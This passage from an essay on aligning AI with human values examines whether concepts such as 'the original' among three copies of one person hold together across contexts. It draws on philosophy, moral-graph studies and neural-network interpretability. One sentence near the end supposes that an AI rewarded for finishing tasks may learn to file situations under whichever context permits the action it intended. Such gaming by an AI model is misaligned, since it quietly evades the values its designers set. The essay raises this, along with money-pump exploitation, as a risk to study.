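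Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, replied that a person's more frequent choices can form a cycle even if every choice follows a ranking. Suppose a person holds each of three rankings a third of the time: a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b. They will then choose a over b, b over c, and c over a two-thirds of the time each. These probabilities add up to 2, the highest total that a mixture of rankings allows. Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets were consistent with such a mixture.

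Other choices change with the way researchers ask. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) found that people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a poor chance of a large one, yet put a higher price on the second bet. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, David Grether and Charles Plott (1979) tried to explain this away, for example by using real money, but the reversals persisted.

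Whether a reversal is a failure to glue depends on what a price means. If choosing and pricing are two ways of asking which bet someone prefers, the answer has only changed with the context, perhaps because naming a price draws attention to the prize. But a price also compares a bet with a sum of money, so someone's preferences may form a circle in which they prefer the safer bet to the riskier one, the riskier one to $5, and $5 to the safer bet.

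These gambles concern small sums of money, and most of the contextuality experiments are even further from values. The instructions included Alice's wishes, and the story specified who was kind and who was evil. One poll, on whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be admitted to the hall of fame, comes closer, and it gave a D of −0.422. None of this shows whether people's judgments about consent, wellbeing or being the same person fit together.

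A proper test of the copies would use the same wording for every pair and let respondents accept both people or neither. It would give each respondent only one pair, as Cervantes and Dzhafarov recommend, because people remember their earlier answers and may adjust later ones to match. That design can show whether disagreement between people with fixed views explains the answers, but not whether any particular person is inconsistent. An AI that looks after one person's savings would also need that person's answers about all three pairs.

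### Comparing human judgments with translations

Once designers have tested both the human judgments and the local translations, they can compare the results. The table assumes that both tests use the same contexts.

| | Local translations glue | Local translations don't glue |
|---|---|---|
| **Human judgments glue** | Neither test finds a fault in these contexts | The translation is at fault, or the AI's model lacks a distinction people use |
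| **Human judgments don't glue** | The translation has changed a judgment, or the survey merged two different questions | The cause is still open |

If the human judgments and the local translations both fit together, designers can use a global translation, though they may have several to choose from. They also need to check interventions separately, as in the example of the two medicines.

If the human judgments fit together but their translations do not, there is no reason to call the concept incoherent. Designers should try other kinds of map, as Bürger and colleagues did for truth. If no reasonable map works, the AI's model may not represent something that people rely on.

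The opposite result, in which only the translations glue, should make designers suspicious. A global translation that matched every human verdict would be a single account of those verdicts, so the human judgments would have to glue too. The translation may overrule somebody's judgment, or it may separate questions that the survey treated as one. For example, an AI that recorded beauty separately for each character in *The Snow Queen* would have a consistent model of the story, but the survey data would still fail the test.

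The three copies belong in the last cell, where both fail. If the concept is incoherent, even a faithful translation should fail, because it reproduces the conflict in the human judgments. But a poor translation could fail for other reasons, and the human conflict would hide this. Both tests may also share a mistake, such as collecting labels instead of rankings, in which case neither the concept nor the AI's world model is at fault.

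As a control, designers could take a concept that people apply consistently, such as which of the three people is tallest, and translate it in the same way for the same pairs. If that translation also fails, the method is faulty. If it works, the method can at least handle these pairs, so the human judgments are a more likely cause. Designers could also repeat the human test with a different form of answer and see whether the conflict disappears.

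*Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* (Yokoyama, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this kind of comparison. The method starts with numbers at each point of a network and linear rules that link neighbouring points. A separate map translates all the numbers into a fixed reference. One calculation uses only the numbers and rules. A second also includes the map and, for a connected network, counts how many independent patterns around loops the map erases. In one example, each of the eight points on a ring carries two numbers. The count is zero if the map keeps both numbers and one if it discards the second. The first calculation gives the same result in both cases, so the difference comes from the map.

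Designers could treat human judgments as the local data and a translation as the map, then hold the judgments fixed while they compare translations. This would help them separate what a translation loses from what was already wrong with the judgments. Yokoyama doesn't discuss values, and warns that a pattern around a loop isn't necessarily an obstruction.

For the copies, the pair rule requires any two people to have opposite numbers, +1 and −1. All three rules hold only if every number is zero. Zero is neither label, and it corresponds to de Blanc's blend of one half for every copy. Yokoyama's method also requires the map to respect every rule, and the only map from this triangle to a fixed reference that does so turns every label into zero. So no choice of map can make the pair rules fit together if each person must get a label.

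Finding which rule is at fault is harder. If designers allow the map to break a rule, they can confine the mismatch to any one of the three pairs by choosing which labels to reverse. Yokoyama defines a score for tracing a problem to particular parts of a network but hasn't tested it. Yokoyama also notes that rings are poorly suited to testing it because the relevant patterns spread around the whole ring.

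## Treating the concept as incoherent: dropping, splitting or repairing it

Suppose designers have tested people's judgments, ruled out the ordinary explanations for a conflict, and concluded that the human concept is incoherent. They could have the AI drop the concept, split it into several, or repair it by giving up one of its rules. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the concept. People call a concept incoherent if its rules contradict one another, if it covers two different things under one name, or if nothing settles which of several things it refers to, but none of these faults makes it empty.

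### Rules that contradict one another

The philosopher Kevin Scharp (2010), in *Replacing Truth*, illustrates contradictory rules with an invented word, "rable", which applies to every table and doesn't apply to anything red. Speakers can use it for years without trouble for things like brown tables, which are rables, and red shirts, which aren't. But under these rules a red table both is and isn't a rable. The rules even seem to prove that red tables don't exist, since nothing can be both.

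An AI could make the same mistake about the three copies if it treated the pair rules as facts. The rules lead to a contradiction if a, b and c all exist, so the AI could conclude that at least one of the three people at the bank isn't there.

Scharp contrasts "rable" with "squircle", a word for anything that is both a square and a circle. "Squircle" is easy to use because nothing can be one, so the right answer is always no. "The original" works differently, and an AI can't safely say that none of the three copies is the original. That answer is one of the two worst by the rules people hold, because it breaks all three pair rules, whereas six other labellings break only one.

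A concept's consistency can also depend on the world in which people use it. Scharp, adapting an example from the philosopher Anil Gupta, describes people who have two tests for whether one object is "up above" another. They go by how things look if they can see both objects, and otherwise check whether the line between the objects is parallel to a fixed direction called Standard Up. The tests agree in a small flat country, but on a round planet they conflict everywhere except near the place where Standard Up points straight up. Nobody could discover this just by thinking about the word. Similarly, the pair rules were consistent until someone made a third copy. Scharp suspects that many human concepts, perhaps most, conflict with the facts in this way. If so, an AI that dropped every inconsistent concept would have few human values left.

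Scharp considers three policies for a concept like this. People can reinterpret their past usage so that the concept was never inconsistent. They can contain the problem by refusing to say whether the concept applies in the troublesome cases. Or they can replace the concept with consistent ones. Scharp prefers replacement if the original concept is useful, with containment as a stopgap.

Containment would let the AI use the pair rules when there are only two copies and make no judgment when there are three. But the AI may not know how many copies there are. If it deals with a and b at the bank, it may not know that c exists in another city. Scharp makes a similar complaint about truth, because whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on facts that its speaker doesn't know.

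Scharp's replacement for truth is a good example of splitting. Two rules make the concept of truth useful. If we accept a claim, we may call it true, and if we call a claim true, we may accept it. The rules produce a contradiction when applied to the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true." As David Ripley (2014) explains in a review of *Replacing Truth*, Scharp gives each rule to a separate concept. "Ascending truth" keeps only the first rule, and "descending truth" keeps only the second. The two concepts agree on ordinary sentences, and Scharp (2018), in *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth*, adds that people can go on using "true" wherever the difference is negligible.

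The same method works for the copies, although none of these philosophers discusses them. The rule that exactly one of any two people is the original combines "at most one" with "at least one". Designers could separate these into two statuses, so that at most one of any two people can be a *holder* and at least one must be an *heir*. Any three people then include at most one holder, because two would break the first rule, and at least two heirs, because two people who weren't heirs would break the second. With two copies, the same person can be the only holder and the only heir, so the old concept works. With three, at least one heir can't be a holder, so the AI has to treat the statuses separately. It might let only the holder sign contracts but protect every heir from harm.

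Ripley warns that nobody can remove the inconsistency from truth without also removing some of its usefulness. People often endorse a whole book by saying that everything in it is true. Neither of Scharp's replacements can do this for every book. *Replacing Truth* itself, for example, asserts sentences that aren't descending true. Asay argues in *Irreplaceable Truth* that the replacements fall short even outside paradoxical contexts. In the case of the copies, someone who asks whether b is the original might learn that b is an heir but not a holder, which doesn't answer the question.

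Ripley also doubts that truth is the right concept to replace. Similar paradoxes arise without it, so Ripley looks for what all the paradoxes share and suspects the concept of a valid argument instead. Designers could investigate the case of the three copies in the same way. If "owner" and "spouse" fail there just as "original" does, the cause may be a shared assumption, such as that each person has only one future, and replacing "original" alone would not address it.

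### One name for two things

Someone can follow consistent rules and still be confused about what they are discussing. Joseph Camp's *Confusion* (2002) gives the example of Fred, whose ant colony contains two big ants, A and B. Fred thinks there is only one and calls it Charley. Suppose A is by the food while B is asleep in a tunnel. Camp would say that Fred's statement "Charley is by the food" is neither true nor false. But if Fred believes that Charley is by the food and that any ant by the food is hungry, he can still validly conclude that Charley is hungry. Camp doesn't accuse Fred of switching between two meanings of "Charley", because Fred doesn't know there are two ants.

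To assess Fred's reasoning, Camp imagines two advisers, one who takes "Charley" to mean A and one who takes it to mean B. Depending on their answers, a simple statement gets a yes, a no, both or neither. An inference is valid if the conclusion gets a yes whenever all the premises do, and avoids a no whenever all the premises do.

MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, finds a flaw in this method. One adviser says that Charley is asleep and not by the food, and the other says that Charley is by the food and not asleep. Both would reject "Charley is asleep and by the food", yet Camp's logic gives it both a yes and a no. MacFarlane tentatively proposes keeping the two perspectives apart and counting an inference as valid if it preserves truth within each. The combined statement is then false from both perspectives. Fred can also use every inference valid in ordinary logic, including the step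 from "P or Q" and "not P" to "Q", which Camp's logic disallows.

An AI that works for Fred shouldn't ignore his wishes about "Charley" just because the name has no single referent. If Fred wants Charley fed, it can feed both ants. If he wants Charley moved to a new tank, it should tell him that there are two ants, because he might not want both moved.

"The original" may be a name of this kind. Suppose only a has the earlier person's body, while a and b have all of that person's memories and c has all except those from the final week. People who used one word for both properties could pick exactly one person from every pair, choosing a over b and c because of the body, and b over c because of the memories. Neither property alone satisfies all the pair rules, but each has a consistent translation that covers all three people. The only holder of the body is a, and the heirs to all the memories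 are a and b. The AI would still have to learn how much people care about each property.

### Reference that nothing settles

In Newton's physics, an object's mass equals its momentum divided by its velocity and is the same for all observers, however they are moving. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no quantity has both properties. *Relativistic mass*, the object's total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, equals momentum divided by velocity but depends on the observer. *Rest mass*, which leaves out the energy of motion, is the same for all observers but doesn't equal momentum divided by velocity. For an object moving at 60% of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 25% larger than the rest mass, but for a passenger jet the difference is less than one part in a trillion.

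In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field asked which of these quantities Newtonian physicists were talking about. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that there is no fact of the matter, and that their word "mass" partially referred to both. Scharp uses the same example to illustrate contradictory rules. One concept can have both faults, contradictory rules and indeterminate reference, because when rules conflict there may be nothing that fits them all and several things that fit some of them.

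We don't have to discard what Newtonian physicists said just because their word "mass" didn't distinguish rest mass from relativistic mass. "A loaded truck has more mass than the same truck empty" is true of both quantities if the truck's speed is the same. "Speeding up doesn't change an object's mass" is true only of rest mass, so we have to choose which quantity it refers to. An AI could treat statements of value the same way, acting on those that are true under every candidate meaning and asking for a decision only when a statement is true under some meanings and false under others.

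John Earman and Arthur Fine deny that "mass" was defective. They argue that it always meant rest mass, and that physicists held a false belief about momentum. Scharp replies that in 1850, anyone who denied the momentum rule would have seemed to be talking about something else. Earman and Fine's approach would repair a value concept by treating one of its rules as a mistaken belief. Physicists have a reason to favour rest mass, which they regard as more fundamental because it doesn't depend on the observer. But the three pair rules are exactly alike, so a designer needs some further difference between a, b and c to justify giving up one rule instead of another.

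### The verdicts that survive

Much of the concept survives even before anyone makes that choice. A designer can treat the six labellings that each break just one pair rule as candidate repairs and check which statements hold in all of them. Philosophers call this method supervaluation. It resembles MacFarlane's proposal, with each labelling as a perspective.

| Statement | Number of the six labellings in which it holds |
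|---|---|
| At least one of the three is the original | 6 |
| At least one of the three is a copy | 6 |
| At least one of a and b is the original | 5 |
| Exactly one of a and b is the original | 4 |
| a is the original | 3 |
| Exactly one of the three is the original | 3 |
| a and b are both originals | 1 |
| All three are originals | 0 |

The statement that at least one of them is the original is more robust than the table suggests. Each pair rule implies it, so it holds as long as people keep any one of the three rules. The AI therefore shouldn't close the earlier person's account as if the owner had died without a successor, and it should treat an accident that would kill all three as a threat to the original. It also has grounds to refuse if all three claim to be originals, since that breaks every rule.

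"Either a is the original or a isn't" holds in all six labellings, although neither half holds in all six. An AI can therefore keep reasoning about the copies in the usual way without deciding whether a is the original.

The counts show how much each statement depends on the choice of repair. They aren't probabilities, because there is no hidden fact for the AI to be uncertain about.

Further judgments can narrow the list. If people would sooner give up the rule about b and c than either of the others, only two labellings remain: either a is the only original, or b and c are originals and a is a copy. If people also insist that there can't be two originals, only the first is left. The repaired concept is then definite, and it conflicts with people's judgments only about b and c.

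### Rescuing a value

Philosophers who debate whether to keep a concept often disagree about values while appearing to disagree about facts. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* uses the example of people who want the world itself to be warm, not merely to feel warm themselves. When scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, some people despair because there is "really" no heat, only particles that have no temperature of their own. Arbital answers that the motion is heat, just as a set of woven threads is a sock. The scientists found out what heat consists of, and those who despair have added the value judgment that warmth matters only if it is a basic ingredient of the universe. Arbital recommends that people keep caring about a thing after learning what it is made of, unless they have a particular reason to stop.

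This default is harder to apply if the thing people valued turns out to be two things. Suppose people had always valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one kind of warmth, then learned that they are different. They might decide that both kinds are valuable, so that each inherits the old value. Or the discovery might make them stop caring about chillies. In the three-copies case, a default rescue would attach some value to having the earlier person's body and some to having all the memories. But c, who lacks only a week of memories, would then get no value from either, which may persuade people that the split left out something they cared about.

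Discovering that a concept is incoherent shows that something has to change, but wanting coherence doesn't settle whether to discard the value or rescue it. Arbital compares someone who is confused about warmth with two people who have resolved the confusion. One has erased every feeling about warmth, and the other feels about moving particles as people once felt about warmth. Each is consistent and has no wish to become like the other, so the confused person needs some other reason to choose between them. Arbital appeals to the intuitions the person still has, which favour keeping warmth. Similarly, an AI would be coherent if it ignored the difference between originals and copies, or if it adopted any of the six labellings.

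Arbital notes that humans are perhaps lucky that they can't rewrite their own emotions. Someone who decides that warmth is worthless still feels its appeal and can change their mind. An AI that deleted a value might have no reason left to reconsider, so designers should demand a stronger argument for deleting a value than for an adjustment they can reverse.

People can rescue a value without rescuing every theory built on it. Suppose people once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric was what made warmth good. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they can attach their original feeling about warmth to the motion of particles. They shouldn't look for the most similar fluid and value that instead. Arbital suggests the same approach for someone who defines goodness as whatever God commands and then stops believing in God. However, people may reasonably want to keep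 a theory that didn't depend on a factual mistake. Arbital leaves open where to draw the line, since some valuable moral beliefs have factual mistakes in their history.

The pair rule could be a basic feeling or a theory. If people hold it because they assume that a person can have only one future, the copying machine makes that assumption false, and designers could go back to the concerns behind the rule. People may want somebody to finish their projects and look after their children, and three copies could share that work. But if people feel on reflection that exactly one of any two copies must be them, whatever machines can do, designers have no underlying concern to go back to. Arbital suggests asking what people would have thought if they had always known the facts. Here, that means asking what someone who grew up among copied people would expect from "the original".

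### When to drop a concept

Some concepts should be dropped, such as Scharp's example of "Boche", a slur whose rules of use imply that all Germans are cruel. Dropping it loses nothing, because "German" already serves any legitimate purpose the slur had. "Rable" can also be dropped, because it serves no purpose. People do need the concept of truth, so Scharp wants to replace it rather than discard it.

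One reason to drop "the original" is that every repair overrules somebody's judgment. If the pair rules are equally firm and the copies differ in no way that anyone cares about, any choice of labelling is arbitrary, and the AI could ruin b's life because of that choice. It might be fairer to stop asking who the original is and treat the three equally.

This is a good reason not to pick a labelling, but it doesn't show that the concept is worthless. The surviving verdicts don't depend on a labelling, and an AI could act on them by dividing the savings equally among a, b and c, because at least one of them has a claim and nothing favours one over the others. An AI that had dropped the concept would lack that reason for giving the money to these three people rather than to the earlier person's relatives or to strangers. The split into holders and heirs helps less in a perfect tie, because someone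 would still have to decide whether there is a holder and who it is.

On a stricter view, a concept must correspond to something in the best available model of the world. Wei Dai (2012), in *Beware Selective Nihilism*, discusses this argument as it applies to personal identity. Most people would hesitate to enter a teleporter that destroys their body and builds a copy elsewhere, and would refuse to let someone gradually turn them into a person with a very different mind, so they seem to value both physical and psychological continuity. Some argue that physical continuity doesn't exist in fundamental physics, so it is crazy to keep valuing it. Wei Dai replies that pain and happiness don't seem to exist in fundamental physics either. Using the argument against physical continuity alone is selective nihilism, because it applies a destructive standard only to values one is already willing to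 lose.

Defenders of the argument could answer that pain and happiness correspond to patterns in the brain, whereas nothing corresponds to the physical continuity that people have in mind. That may be right, but it is a different argument, because it requires designers to try to rescue each value and show that the attempt fails, rather than just observe that the value is missing from physics.

The same test applies to arguments from contradiction. If designers drop "the original" because its rules conflict when a third copy appears, they should ask whether they would also drop the concept of truth because of the liar paradox, or disregard a person's preferences because that person's choices are sometimes circular. If not, they need another reason to drop "the original". For example, people may no longer care about it, or other concepts may already cover what they care about.

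Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* allows that perhaps no value can be saved. But that possibility applies to pain and happiness as much as to identity, so an AI that discarded only identity would be applying the argument selectively.

Dropping a value can also have wide effects. Kahane (2017), in *If Nothing Matters*, considers it very unlikely that life would go on much as before if people became convinced that nothing matters, though some philosophers think it would. Losing one concept is far less drastic than losing them all, but an AI may have less to fall back on than people do. Someone who stops believing in originals will probably still feel loyal to a friend's copies. An AI whose instructions protect "the original" and nobody else would have no reason to honour the earlier person's medical instructions once it decided the word meant nothing.

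Designers should therefore list what a concept does before they let an AI drop it. People use "the original" to decide who gets the savings and whom the instructions to doctors cover, and to reassure someone about to enter the machine. The three people who come out might split the savings equally. The instructions might apply to all three, since each remembers giving them or at least having similar wishes. Neither arrangement settles which of the three the person entering the machine will wake up as. If people decide, on reflection, that this question has no answer and that they can live without one, the AI could drop the concept without failing anyone who relied on it.

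## Keeping separate values for separate contexts

Repairing "the original" always means giving up one of the three pair rules. Designers could instead keep all three rules and drop the assumption that "original" means the same thing in every pair. The concept then becomes a *context-indexed value*, which has its own meaning in each context and no context-free version.

### A separate copy of each variable

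Designers build such a value by replacing each variable with one copy for every context that contains it. The label of a becomes two variables, "a's label beside b" and "a's label beside c", and the labels of b and c are split the same way. The contexts then have no variables in common, so their answers can't conflict, and a list of all the answers is always a global translation. If the local data are probabilities, choosing each context's answer independently of the others gives a joint distribution that reproduces all of them. Contextuality-by-Default also starts by making these copies, but it then calculates how often the copies of a variable could agree, whereas a context-indexed value doesn't require them to agree.

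The six new variables for the three copies have 64 possible assignments. Eight of these satisfy all three pair rules, one for each way to pick one original from each pair.

The construction works on any data, even when the data are incompatible or a designer has made a mistake in one of the contexts. Designers therefore need some other reason to think that the concept really varies by context.

### Wellbeing, privacy and hardness

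Wellbeing may be a concept of this kind. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that a development economist, a doctor and a close friend use different standards when they judge how well someone is doing. Her main example is Masha, a pregnant woman who slips on ice. A passer-by asks how she is and concludes that she is doing well, because she isn't in terrible pain and can get home. A friend who asks the same question in confidence considers her hopes and whether she is depressed, and concludes that she isn't doing well. A social worker thinks she is doing well because she has money and people to rely on. Nothing in Masha's life changes between these judgments. Alexandrova concludes that which goods count, and how much of each someone needs, depend on the context.

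Alexandrova also argues, on practical grounds, that the main philosophical theories do not help a researcher decide whether a questionnaire for diabetes patients measures wellbeing. These theories say that wellbeing consists of pleasure, of getting what one wants, or of a list of goods. According to a review of her book *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being*, she favours "mid-level" theories, each of which fits a particular kind of person in particular circumstances.

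Fletcher (2019), in *Against contextualism about prudential discourse*, accepts part of this. How well someone must be doing to count as "doing well" varies, just as the height that counts as tall does. But he denies that wellbeing itself changes. If it did, the passer-by could tell the friend that Masha is doing OK, and the friend could reply, "Yes. And Masha is not doing ok." This sounds wrong. The friend would instead disagree, and the passer-by would explain that he meant only physically. Fletcher compares him to an electrician who has checked only the wiring in a flat, which is one aspect of its safety, and is speaking loosely when he calls the flat safe.

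If Fletcher is right, designers don't need to index wellbeing to context. They need separate variables for Masha's pain, her hopes and her resources, each with the same meaning everywhere, and these would glue. How she is doing overall would be a further question. A defender of Alexandrova could answer that when the passer-by and the friend meet, they enter a new context and need a standard for it. But their two old standards don't supply one. An AI with an hour to spend on Masha would have the same problem if it had to choose between driving her home and talking to her about her depression.

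The philosopher Steve Campbell argues that we have several concepts of wellbeing because our judgments about it contradict each other. Rewards and punishments seem to work only through what a person cares about, which suggests that wellbeing depends on a person's attitudes. Yet we can pity a habitual liar who is proud of lying, which suggests that it doesn't. Fletcher replies that if these judgments really conflicted, the concept might be incoherent. He doesn't think they do, because some aspects of wellbeing can depend on a person's attitudes while others don't. Designers therefore have to rule out both an incoherent concept and a single concept with several aspects before they treat conflicting judgments as a reason to keep separate values for separate contexts.

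Privacy is a better candidate. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* holds that people want information to flow in ways that suit the setting in which they shared it, rather than stay secret. The norms of a setting cover the kind of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. A patient expects a doctor to know about an illness and keep it confidential. A doctor who tells the patient's employer breaks this norm, even though the doctor and the employer may each properly know many things about the patient. A list of private facts could not capture this norm, because it depends on who shares the information with whom.

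Nissenbaum's norms are easier to apply than the pair rules because each one describes a whole flow of information, including the recipient. An AI that knows the details of a flow can often look up a single answer. Applying the norms is harder when the AI combines information from several settings. An assistant that reads both someone's medical messages and their work email could infer something that neither their doctor nor their employer knows, and there may be no norm in either setting for what the assistant should do with that inference.

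Mark Wilson's *Wandering Significance* (2006) describes many ordinary concepts as linked patches, like the pages of an atlas. One of his examples is "hardness". Engineers may test a metal by pressing a point into it and a mineral by scratching it, and the two tests may rank materials differently. People rarely notice, because they have learned which test suits which material and how far a result from one patch applies in the next. Copying every variable keeps the patches but removes all these links, so designers who want an AI to use a concept as people do would have to restore them.

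### Collecting values by context

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to gather values in this form. They recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and one about what weapons the January 6 rioters used. The language model GPT-4 interviewed each person about what the chatbot should consider in its answer, then summarised the person's value on a "values card", which lists what someone with that value pays attention to.

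Participants then read stories, also by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added a link from the old value to the new one for that context. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers chose a value for a context using PageRank, an algorithm first designed to rank web pages, which gives a value more weight when highly ranked values link to it.

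Participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes; 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. But the study is weaker evidence that values depend on context. When participants saw a mixture of cards, they chose those written for other questions 38.3% of the time and those written for their own question 38.2% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values generalise. The result also suggests that the values depended little on the question, although the software had selected cards similar to the participant's own, which may have hidden some differences.

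The graph contained one small cycle, in which the links led from value to value and back to the start. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored its links, and write that their process has no way to handle cycles. They suggest giving people separate personal models or holding a vote. Finding only one cycle is limited reassurance, because 100 links can cover less than 3% of the 3,570 pairs that 85 values form, which left few opportunities for a cycle. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

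Later work has produced models but few tests of the idea. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to fine-tune an open model and have crowd workers evaluate it, but the project's final report gives no results. The Meaning Alignment Institute fine-tuned *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model, on synthetic conversations with an explicit representation of values. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) include such methods among "thick models of value", which record why people value something as well as what they choose. The paper describes these models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

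In the moral graph, a language model wrote the descriptions of the contexts. Freire and Khamassi (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, instead learn contexts from people's judgments. For each kind of action, their system groups scenarios in which people's verdicts follow similar patterns, then looks for neutral features that explain the groups. The system agreed with the majority about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as a language model given only a prompt. Designers can use this method to find contexts that people distinguish, but it doesn't settle what an AI should do when a choice belongs to two of them.

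### Explanations that change with the input

Researchers who study neural networks face a similar choice when a simple causal model explains a network on some inputs but not on others. In an early paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) kept the simple model and restricted the inputs. They studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 1,000 examples, they tried about a million interchange interventions, one for each ordered pair. They linked two examples if the interventions in both directions gave the results the simple model predicted, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. For the language model BERT, these groups contained a significant share of the examples for almost every variable tested. The groups were much smaller for a weaker network.

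Although checking pairs isn't enough for the copies, checking every pair in a group was enough here because each intervention involves only two examples.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) consider this method too rigid, because a single failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group. They let the simple model change with the input instead. In their main experiment, they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At each layer they looked for the separate numbers, the sum of any two, and the total.

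Through layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In the layers between, every candidate except the total was only partly accurate. The sum of the first two numbers did better than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when processing the second. They conclude that within one of these layers, the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

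Their combined model therefore divides the 1,000 possible inputs into groups and gives each group its own intermediate variable, which stays inactive for inputs in other groups. It might use the sum of the first two numbers for some inputs and the sum of the last two for others. This indexes the explanation by context. Inputs that no candidate explains well go to a trivial model, which specifies only that the network outputs the total. This model is always correct but doesn't explain how the network adds.

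This creates a trade-off between faithfulness, which is the accuracy of the swaps, and strength, which is the share of inputs that get a non-trivial explanation. At layer 7, when the researchers required at least 90% accuracy, combinations explained more inputs than any of their component models did alone. When they required only 80%, the single models did just as well. The gain was clearer in a second task with 64 logical expressions. In one comparison, single models explained at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, and their combination explained 75%. Another combination reached 88%.

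A designer who indexed values this way would face two difficulties. First, Pîslar and colleagues form the groups by checking which inputs each model explains, so a group may have no description that people would recognise. They could check every input because there were only 1,000 possible sums, but an AI in a new situation has to identify which context the situation belongs to before it acts. Second, the method scores swaps only within a group. If two groups had 500 inputs each, about half of all pairs would cross from one group to the other, and the method would not score them.

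### A money pump

In the three-copies case, six of the eight indexed assignments rank the three people, and designers could replace those six with the comparative reading of "original". The other two are cyclic, as real people's choices sometimes are.

Someone can exploit a circle of preferences to drain an AI's resources. Economists call this a *money pump*. Suppose an AI looks after $10,000 of the earlier person's savings for whoever is the original. The account has one beneficiary at a time, and the bank charges it $100 for each change. The AI considers it worth $100 to have the right person as beneficiary. Its indexed values favour a over b, b over c, and c over a, and the current beneficiary is b. Someone, perhaps a bank employee, asks the AI to consider one pair after another.

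| Pair the AI considers | Change of beneficiary | Savings left |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | from b to a | $9,900 |
| a and c | from a to c | $9,800 |
| b and c | from c to b | $9,700 |

After three changes, b is the beneficiary again and $300 is gone, and after a hundred the account is empty. If the AI's choices had followed a ranking, it would have stopped at the top person after at most two changes.

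Indexing the AI's values by context does not index the savings, which are the same money in every context. At the end, b has a claim to less of that money, while a and c have gained nothing. A defender of indexing could still deny that the AI contradicts itself, because it never prefers a to b and also b to a, and "the original beside b" and "the original beside c" are different properties by design. One could even say that every step satisfied the AI's preferences.

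### Choices that involve all three

When a, b and c come to the bank together, the AI has no value to apply, because the trio isn't one of its contexts. Designers could add it as a fourth context, but indexing doesn't constrain the new entry. Any of the trio's eight possible labellings is formally consistent with any of the eight sets of pair choices. For example, the AI could choose a over c and b over c, and then declare c the only original when all three are present. Picking the person who wins both of their pairs would be more sensible, but this is an extra rule, and nobody wins both when the pair choices form a circle.

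Indexing values to contexts also gives people a reason to influence which context applies. Suppose an AI chooses among whoever comes to the bank, and it chooses a over b and c, and b over c. Then b benefits from going with c on a day when a is away. If the choices instead form a circle, each person would like to bring the one they would be chosen over and avoid the one who would be chosen over them. Companies could similarly describe a service that collects people's heart rates as fitness rather than medicine, so that looser privacy norms apply. If training rewards an AI for finishing tasks, the AI itself may learn to classify situations under whichever context permits the action it was about to take.

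The natural remedy, defining the context by who is affected rather than by who asks, would leave the AI with no guidance about the savings, even when only two of the three people were present. Every decision about the savings affects a, b and c, whoever is at the bank, so the pair rules would never apply to them. The pair rules would still apply to matters in which the third person has no stake.

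### Cross-context rules, plans and limits

Designers could add rules for acts that cross contexts, which would restore some of Wilson's links. A cautious rule would permit only acts that satisfy every context they touch. For the trio, this would forbid all eight labellings, since each breaks at least one pair rule. A lenient rule would forbid only acts that fail in every context they touch, which would exclude two labellings and leave six. A useful rule has to add something new, for example that the three should share the savings equally. Such a rule may well be fair, but it would come from a judgment about fairness that the indexed values don't supply.

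Another reply is that the AI should plan ahead. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts a plan for a whole series of decisions and keeps to it, even when it would choose differently if it considered a later decision by itself. An AI that foresaw all three offers would see that accepting them leads back to b with $300 less, and could decide at the start to keep b. That means refusing a change that its value for a and b favours. Any plan that avoids the full circle requires the AI to refuse at least one such change, and so to act against one of its indexed values, much as a repair overrules one of the pair rules.

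The AI would need less foresight if it instead refused to pay to return to a beneficiary it had already replaced. It would accept the first two changes, paying $200 in total, and refuse the third. This stops the pump, but whoever makes the offers can still choose the result, since stopping after one offer makes the beneficiary a and stopping after two makes it c. Both plans also require the AI to remember what it did in other contexts, so it can't follow either if it handles each request in a separate conversation with no shared memory.

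Designers can also restrict the AI to acting on an indexed value only when the context is clear, the effects stay within that context, and someone can undo the act. Under these limits it might pass on a person's wishes to their doctor but not change the beneficiary of an account. Even a crude limit of one change a year would help, because the pump would then take a century to empty the account. Klingefjord and colleagues instead leave the choice to the model's discretion when people's values conflict and no balancing value resolves the conflict. The moral graph makes no recommendation in these cases, which arose about 4% of the time in their study. That discretion may be harmless when a chatbot is advising a parent about homework, but it would be risky when three people claim the same money.

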